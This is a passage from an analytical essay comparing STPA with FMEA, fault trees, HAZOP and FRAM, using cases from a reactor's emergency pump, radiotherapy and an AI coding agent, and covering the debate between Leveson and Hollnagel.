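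Siddique proposes three alternatives to reviewing a model's draft. People and the model can work separately before a lead analyst merges the results, people can finish their own analysis before asking the model to look for gaps, or the team can limit the model to formatting and cross-references. The second is probably the easiest for a small team to adopt, because it only changes the order of familiar tasks.

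### Whether a model can stand in for stakeholders

Much of what stakeholders contribute is typical, and a language model can propose typical contexts even if it has no information about the particular ward or street. For example, it could suggest that an insulin system might exhaust a patient's carer, or that alerts become less reliable where a disease is rare. Asking it for indirect stakeholders, as Hong and colleagues did, may reveal a group that the team forgot. The road-closure flaw was in a design document, so a model with access to that document might have found it too.

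Tetteh and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They repeated their test on a program that reviews code, using a description that did not mention logging, fixed model versions or attempts to manipulate the model. The two Claude models still covered all eight operating rules, so they evidently had enough information about such programs to supply dangers that the description left out.

Another test shows the limits of this ability. The researchers shortened the description of their own program, leaving out the component that compares models, and the weaker pair of models produced nothing about that component. A stronger model might have guessed that it existed, but nothing in the description would have confirmed the guess. Similarly, a model can generate the question of whether nurses feel free to overrule an alert, but the answer at a given hospital depends on what its nurses have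 experienced.

Access to local data would narrow this gap. An AI agent that could read a hospital's logs might be able to estimate how common sepsis is on each ward, how late the readings arrive and how often staff overrule alerts. It might also find a pattern that no single employee has seen. It would still miss whatever nobody records, such as a check that staff skip on busy nights.

These comparisons test models against documents or other analyses, not against the knowledge of people at a site, so they do not settle the question. Researchers could make that comparison directly by giving a model everything the team has, asking it for contexts, and then interviewing the staff. They could count the contexts that only the model or only the staff supplied and see which of them later contributed to incidents.

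Even with better predictions, a model could not fully replace stakeholders, because they also decide which losses they are unwilling to accept. A benefit claimant cannot challenge a decision based on a simulated claimant's answers. A model is more useful for preparing the interviews. If it lists late readings as a possibility, the analyst can ask the records staff when readings last arrived late and who noticed.

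## How STPA compares with other methods, and what it misses

An organisation could use the staff and time that an STPA requires for another method instead. Engineers have used some of the alternatives since the early 1960s, and regulators such as the NRC have far more experience with them than with STPA. The case for STPA therefore depends on whether it finds hazards that the older methods miss, and on how much STPA itself misses. Many studies report what STPA found in a system, but few also applied another method under the same conditions.

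### What analysts ask in each method

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system or step of a procedure could fail and what would follow. They usually rank the failures by risk priority number. On the neonatal ward, "the connection to the bedside monitor breaks" would be an obvious entry, while a working connection that delivers readings every four hours is easier to overlook.

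To draw a *fault tree*, analysts start with an event they want to prevent and ask which failures, alone or together, could cause it. If the event is an infant's sepsis going untreated, one branch might combine a program that gives no alert with a nurse who is busy elsewhere.

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. A team asks what would happen if each flow in the design departed from the designers' intention, using guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". SHARD, the method from the mammography study, applies the same idea to software, and its guide word "late" would prompt a team to consider the delayed readings.

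Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, devised the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM). Analysts describe how people and machines normally do the work and how each activity varies from day to day. They then look for variations that could combine to cause harm even when nothing fails and nobody breaks a rule.

STPA has more in common with these methods than its theory suggests. At a 2013 hearing of a committee that advises the NRC, one member said that STPA's types of unsafe control action (UCA) were very close to HAZOP's guide words. Thomas agreed, but said that HAZOP's words came from experience and STPA's from control theory. In practice, the bigger difference is that STPA analysts apply the words to commands and must then state a context.

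### A blind test on a reactor's emergency pump

The best-known comparison comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. Its team examined six methods and described the work at the same hearing. One example was a high-pressure coolant injection system, in which a steam turbine drives a pump that sends water into a reactor.

An admission valve lets steam into the turbine, and a governor valve regulates its speed. When the admission valve is 17% open, a switch sends the flow-control software an enabling signal, which means somebody wants the pump to run. If the turbine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) before that signal arrives, the software treats this as a sign of leaked steam and closes the governor valve to protect the turbine. A turbine starting from a standstill can't reach 1,000 rpm that early.

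At one plant, the admission valve leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 rpm when operators started the pump for a routine test. The governor valve was also wide open, because it would reset only at a much lower speed. The turbine passed 1,000 rpm before the signal came, and the software shut it down. The operators tried two or three times with the same result. The start command would have been safe with the turbine at rest, but their display showed water flow and not turbine speed, so they did not know it was already turning. The designers knew that valves leak, but they had not foreseen that a leak could make the system shut itself down when it was called on to run.

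Bruce Geddes, a control engineer on the EPRI team, gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. About three days later they sent back a list of ways the system could misbehave. The list included the cause the plant had identified, an enabling signal that arrives too late. Geddes told the committee that neither a component-level FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed this cause.

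Finding the cause from a block diagram is impressive and shows that STPA can turn up a dangerous interaction without hindsight, but the test is much weaker as a comparison of methods. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, shows the entry that matched. It is one of about a dozen possible causes listed under a different UCA, opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast, whereas in the real event the valve closed. Geddes, who knew the answer, decided that the entry counted as a match. A long list also has a good chance of including any given cause, and the number of entries that pointed to no real problem matters because someone has to work through them.

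The judgment that FMEA and fault trees would have missed the cause has a similar weakness, because the team members who made it already knew the cause. In the EPRI team's account, only the two people from MIT, one of whom helped develop STPA, worked without knowledge of the event.

In another of EPRI's examples, the older methods did better. A cooling-water system had a main controller and a backup. The FMEA stopped at "the backup takes over" because it considered one failure at a time. A fault tree quickly found pairs of failures that would disable both controllers. Geddes said that an FMEA of this system could run to thousands of pages without identifying those pairs. A committee member objected that nothing in FMEA had prevented the analyst from asking whether the backup worked, so the analyst was at least partly responsible for the gap.

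The team did not recommend STPA as a replacement for other methods. A later NRC meeting note records the team's view that no single method was sufficient. One combination the team proposed was to use a fault tree to find the most important equipment, then STPA to find how the software could misuse it. Any new findings from STPA would go back into the fault tree.

### Testing only on cases that others missed

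Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes a larger exercise in which 59 NRC staff learned the basics of STPA through seminars and workshops. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people applied STPA to two real nuclear systems without knowing that these systems had caused problems in service. Every group found real flaws that the original design teams had overlooked, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

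No group used another method, and an STPA expert was on hand throughout. The choice of systems also favoured STPA, because each contained flaws that professional teams had missed with standard techniques. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, and that two equally good methods each find 80 of them independently. The first method misses 20, and the second finds 80% of those:

20 × 0.8 = 16

In an experiment that used only those 20 flaws, the second method would score 80% and the first would score zero. Using only flaws that the second method had missed would reverse the result. The coolant pump case has the same problem, since EPRI chose an event that the plant's own analyses had missed. A fair trial would also include flaws that FMEA found and an STPA team missed.

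Thomas also cites the EPRI work as independent of STPA's developers, which is hard to accept because Thomas did the blind analysis. The NRC staff's assessment was more cautious than the headline results. They thought STPA would complement their existing reviews, but pointed out that the agency had no criteria for judging a company's STPA or the competence of the people who did it.

### Giving every method the same task

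Controlled experiments avoid the bias of choosing cases where one method has already failed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to understand or use.

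In a case study, Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, 2019). Both methods found nearly every type of hazard in the study, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors.

These results are believable because an analyst who goes through a parts list will think of more broken parts, and one who goes through commands will think of more wrong commands. The comparison at Loviisa fits too, since STPA mainly added detail about operators there. But beginners' results may not generalize to experienced teams, and more requirements are an advantage only if the extra ones matter. Neither study could check whether they did, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to compare the results with.

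### Radiotherapy

Hospitals have analysed radiotherapy with both FMEA and STPA for years, so it should be a good field for comparing them. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 studies, of which three-quarters used FMEA and six used STPA.

Only one of those six, by Pawlicki and colleagues in 2016, also included an FMEA. It covered stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams at a small target. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of them above the team's threshold for high risk. The STPA produced 83 UCAs and 472 causal scenarios. These counts don't show which method found more, because a failure mode, a UCA and a causal scenario are different kinds of entry.

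Counts also vary within a single method. The review lists an FMEA of radiosurgery that found 135, 104 and 146 failure modes at three sites. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the sites, but a 40% gap between two methods would mean little if one method can produce a gap that large by itself.

Two later papers used STPA on treatments that change to follow the patient's anatomy. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, studied a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that staff use to make a new treatment plan from an image taken in the same session. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, studied a machine that follows the target's movement while the beam is on. Both papers treat the software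 as automation in general, so their results apply to learned components only by analogy.

| | Plan adapted in each session | Beam adapted in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| UCAs | 496 | 108 |
| Causes | 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes | 595 scenarios |
| Taken further | 239 UCAs | 61 scenarios |
| Basis for the choice | Existing checks might not catch them | Staff found them "interesting" |

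Both teams followed the patient from the first preparations to treatment, but one control structure has nearly six times as many control actions as the other. The number of UCAs per control action is similar, at about four and five. Most of the difference in total UCAs therefore comes from how much detail each team put in its control structure, and is little evidence of which treatment is more dangerous.

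Foote and colleagues stress that most of their UCAs came from interactions between users and the system, not from system failures. That is partly because, in their model, only staff were controllers, sending control actions to the software and receiving feedback from it. An unsafe choice by the software would therefore be recorded as misleading feedback or as a cause, rather than as a UCA. Similarly, a learned detector is left out of step 3 if analysts draw it as a sensor.

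The two teams also had to decide which findings to act on. Hindmarsh and colleagues' clinical partners considered a scenario "interesting" if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the adaptive system, or if it was hard to prevent. Focusing on these scenarios is a sensible use of limited time if the existing checks work. But if everyone assumes that someone is already dealing with a familiar and deadly scenario, it could rank below an unusual one.

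The review found that recommended measures tended to add to a department's workload. At Massachusetts General, rushing was the second most common cause, at 17% of instances, and the new measures included a team meeting before each treatment, a written note afterwards and a further review by a second physicist. Each may be worthwhile, but together they take more time from staff who already had too little.

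None of this shows whether patients were safer. The hospital started treatments while the analysis was still under way and kept changing both, so Foote and colleagues could not measure the effect on errors. They cite a more informative check of an FMEA for the same type of treatment system. After a year of adaptive treatments, Wegener and colleagues compared the FMEA's predictions with every reported safety event. Some of the original concerns turned out not to apply, and the FMEA had missed several failures. A team using STPA could make the same comparison. Although reported events are also an incomplete record, this would be more useful than another count of scenarios.

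### Three methods on one AI deployment

Studies of AI-enabled systems offer even less to compare. Eight of the ten studies used only STPA: Rismani and colleagues' study of three systems, and those of the delivery drone, the skin-lesion program, the driverless car near pedestrians, the Aerospace Corporation's language models, the imaginary intelligence agency, the hiking assistant and the calendar agent. The MammoBot team also used SHARD, but mostly for different kinds of problem. Only Carlucci and colleagues applied several methods to the same system, a company's internal coding agent.

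Besides STPA and FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). In STECA, analysts read a description of how an organisation intends to run a system and check whether every responsibility has an owner and every controller gets feedback. Carlucci and colleagues wrote this description themselves from public documents.

| Method | What it mainly brought out |
|---|---|
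| STECA | Duties that the public documents describe without saying who carries them out |
| STPA | Correct decisions that take effect too late to help |
| FRAM | Ordinary adjustments that gradually leave safeguards less suited to the system |

STECA shows that the documents assign nobody to keep a rule up to date, and FRAM complements this by suggesting what could happen to the rule over the following months. An STPA team could also have found the missing owner, since it would show up as a missing controller or feedback path. The slow change is harder to find from a list of control actions.

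Carlucci and colleagues did all three analyses in parallel and did not score them against each other, so the study can't show that one method finds more than another. They also had no access to the company's operations. This matters most for FRAM, which is meant to examine work as people actually do it. If the public documents don't assign a duty to anyone, the company may still have assigned it internally. FRAM also normally assumes that technology varies little, and they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent.

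They set aside FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP without trying them. Their reasons are plausible, for example that fault trees work best when a clear event starts the accident. But we don't know what the older methods would have found in the same system, and they would probably have found something. An FMEA could at least list what follows if a monitoring service stops running.

### Objections to STPA, and how well the replies hold up

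#### Persuasion and shared decisions

Critics can fairly say that a diagram of commands and feedback represents a conversation as a chain of command. In the treatment room at Massachusetts General, two therapists, a physicist, a dosimetrist (who plans radiation doses) and an oncologist work together on the day's plan. A control diagram can show which of them approves the plan and what information each receives. It does not show that the physicist might doubt the plan but let the matter drop on seeing the patient waiting on the table.

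STPA can represent this problem once somebody has noticed it. Analysts can draw the group as one controller or add sideways arrows between its members, record what each person believes, and then write "The team approves the new plan while one member doubts that it is correct". But none of the four steps prompts them to look for the problem, and the arrow from physicist to oncologist looks the same whether the oncologist welcomes objections or punishes them. Analysts would learn more from watching the team at work than from refining the diagram.

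#### Slow change without a starting event

Some systems become unsafe so gradually that no initiating event marks the change, as with the hygiene campaign on ward A. Suppose 10% of assessments there involve sepsis at first, and this share falls by a tenth of its current value every quarter. If the program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of alerts that are true falls from 47% to about 19% in three years.

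The ward can create such a day by agreeing in advance to reset the threshold once fewer than one alert in five proves true, in which case it will act in the twelfth quarter. In the initiating-event statement, the slow decline then belongs under context, and the occurrence is something ordinary, such as a tired physician dismissing a true alert. This works well for any decline that somebody thought to measure. For other declines, FRAM has an advantage because its analysts start from everyday adjustments and ask where these lead if they all push in the same direction.

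#### Contexts nobody thought of

The *STPA Handbook* lists as one of STPA's advantages that teams can identify early the "unknown unknowns" they used to discover only in operation. The coolant pump example gives this claim some support, because filling in a context table makes people consider combinations they would otherwise skip based on experience. When the EPRI team was filling one in, Geddes wanted to dismiss a row in which the turbine was too slow and the water flow too high, because he thought that could not happen. Thomas kept it because valves leak and equipment breaks.

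Unlike exercise in the insulin example, however, turbine speed was already one of the variables, so its awkward values came up automatically. STPA is better described as finding unexamined combinations of conditions that somebody already knew about. Other methods share this limit, so the objection counts more against the handbook's wording than against choosing STPA.

#### Models nobody can see into

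Hindmarsh and colleagues analysed the treatment machine's algorithms as black boxes. The hospital could change the algorithms' settings, but the manufacturer controlled everything else, so the researchers concentrated on what the hospital could do. A team with a learned model can also treat it as a black box if the team has a control that works when the model is wrong.

That is enough for the hospital, but the hazard remains if every organisation leaves the box for another to analyse. The manufacturer can examine its training data and test results, so it should do its own analysis, and the hospital needs to know which conditions that analysis covered. If even the manufacturer can't say what the model responds to, experiments like those with the drone have to replace causal tracing. FMEA would not do better here, because the failure mode "the model gives a wrong output" doesn't explain why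 the output is wrong.

#### Systems that keep changing

Foote and colleagues' team met once a month for a year and also worked between meetings. By the end, the staff had gained experience and the workflow had changed. The researchers expected some of their own precautions to become unnecessary if adaptive treatment became routine. A supplier that updates an AI model every month would release twelve versions during an analysis that long.

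A team does not have to redo the whole analysis after each update, because the losses and hazards usually stay the same. References between entries help the team find what to recheck, but only for dependencies it recorded. If a new version responds to something the old one ignored, the existing diagram has no arrow for it. The team therefore also needs tests that it repeats for every version, and a rule for how large a change must be before it re-examines the contexts.

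### Leveson's dispute with Hollnagel

Some of these objections come from a wider disagreement about what safety work is for. Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" to mean trying to make as few things as possible go wrong, mostly by reacting to accidents. He prefers "Safety-II", which means trying to make as many things as possible go right, including by studying how people adapt to varying conditions and usually succeed.

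Leveson, in *Safety-III* (2026), argues that Safety-I doesn't describe how anyone works. Hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they control infections, and engineers have tried to prevent accidents for at least a century. Leveson objects to Safety-II because "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day, so more success doesn't necessarily mean less harm. A long run without accidents can also make people more confident while the danger stays the same. Leveson's alternative, "Safety-III", uses the systems theory behind STPA to find hazards and design controls against them.

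The paper also criticises the theory of *high reliability organisations*, which draws lessons from organisations with unusually few accidents. Leveson argues that its supporters confuse reliability with safety. She adds that organisations that followed the theory closely have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the reports on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

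The argument about vague terms is convincing. The evidence from accidents is weaker, because it leaves out organisations that followed the same principles and had no disaster. Leveson's main success story is the steep fall in aviation accidents, but much of that fall came before STPA existed, when engineers relied on the older techniques. The fall supports designing for safety in advance, but it can't show that STPA does this better than a fault tree. Leveson also writes that other industries are phasing out FMEA because it can't handle complex systems, just as healthcare takes it up. If so, engineers have come to prefer other methods, but that doesn't show that those methods prevent more accidents.

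The published replies address an earlier version of the argument, Leveson's *Safety III* (2020). *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, on the Danish patient-safety site patientsikkerhed.dk, objects that Leveson builds on models from the Second World War, so the third approach predates the other two. Leveson would probably accept that the approach has old roots, since the 2026 paper says that parts of Safety-III are 70 years old, but an old method may still be the better one. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, argues that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree. This is a fair description of STPA, which deliberately leaves out probabilities.

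Others reject the idea of causation behind STPA. *Sorry about message just sent* (Leveson, 2013) quotes a critic who objected to redefining a concept that had served science well for centuries. Analysts don't need to settle that dispute. In practice, as with Mars Polar Lander, what matters is which explanation leads someone to ask the right question beforehand.

The more practical disagreement is about how much designers can foresee. Surfing Complexity (2024), a blog, contrasts Leveson with many people in resilience engineering, Hollnagel's field. Leveson thinks the design should contain controls that eliminate or reduce the hazards, so an accident is always evidence of a design error. Resilience engineers expect any design to face situations that nobody planned for, and they put more weight on the people who have to cope with them. The two positions partly overlap, because Leveson also wants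 designs that leave people room to be flexible.

The choice between STPA and Safety-II for finding initiating events depends largely on timing. Before a system enters service, Safety-II has little everyday work to study, but an STPA team can already work from a diagram. Once the system is running, observation can supply contexts that no diagram contains. At the plant with the emergency pump, a designer using STPA could have found the late signal before anyone installed the software. Someone watching the maintenance work before the test could have learned that the turbine was still turning when the work ended.
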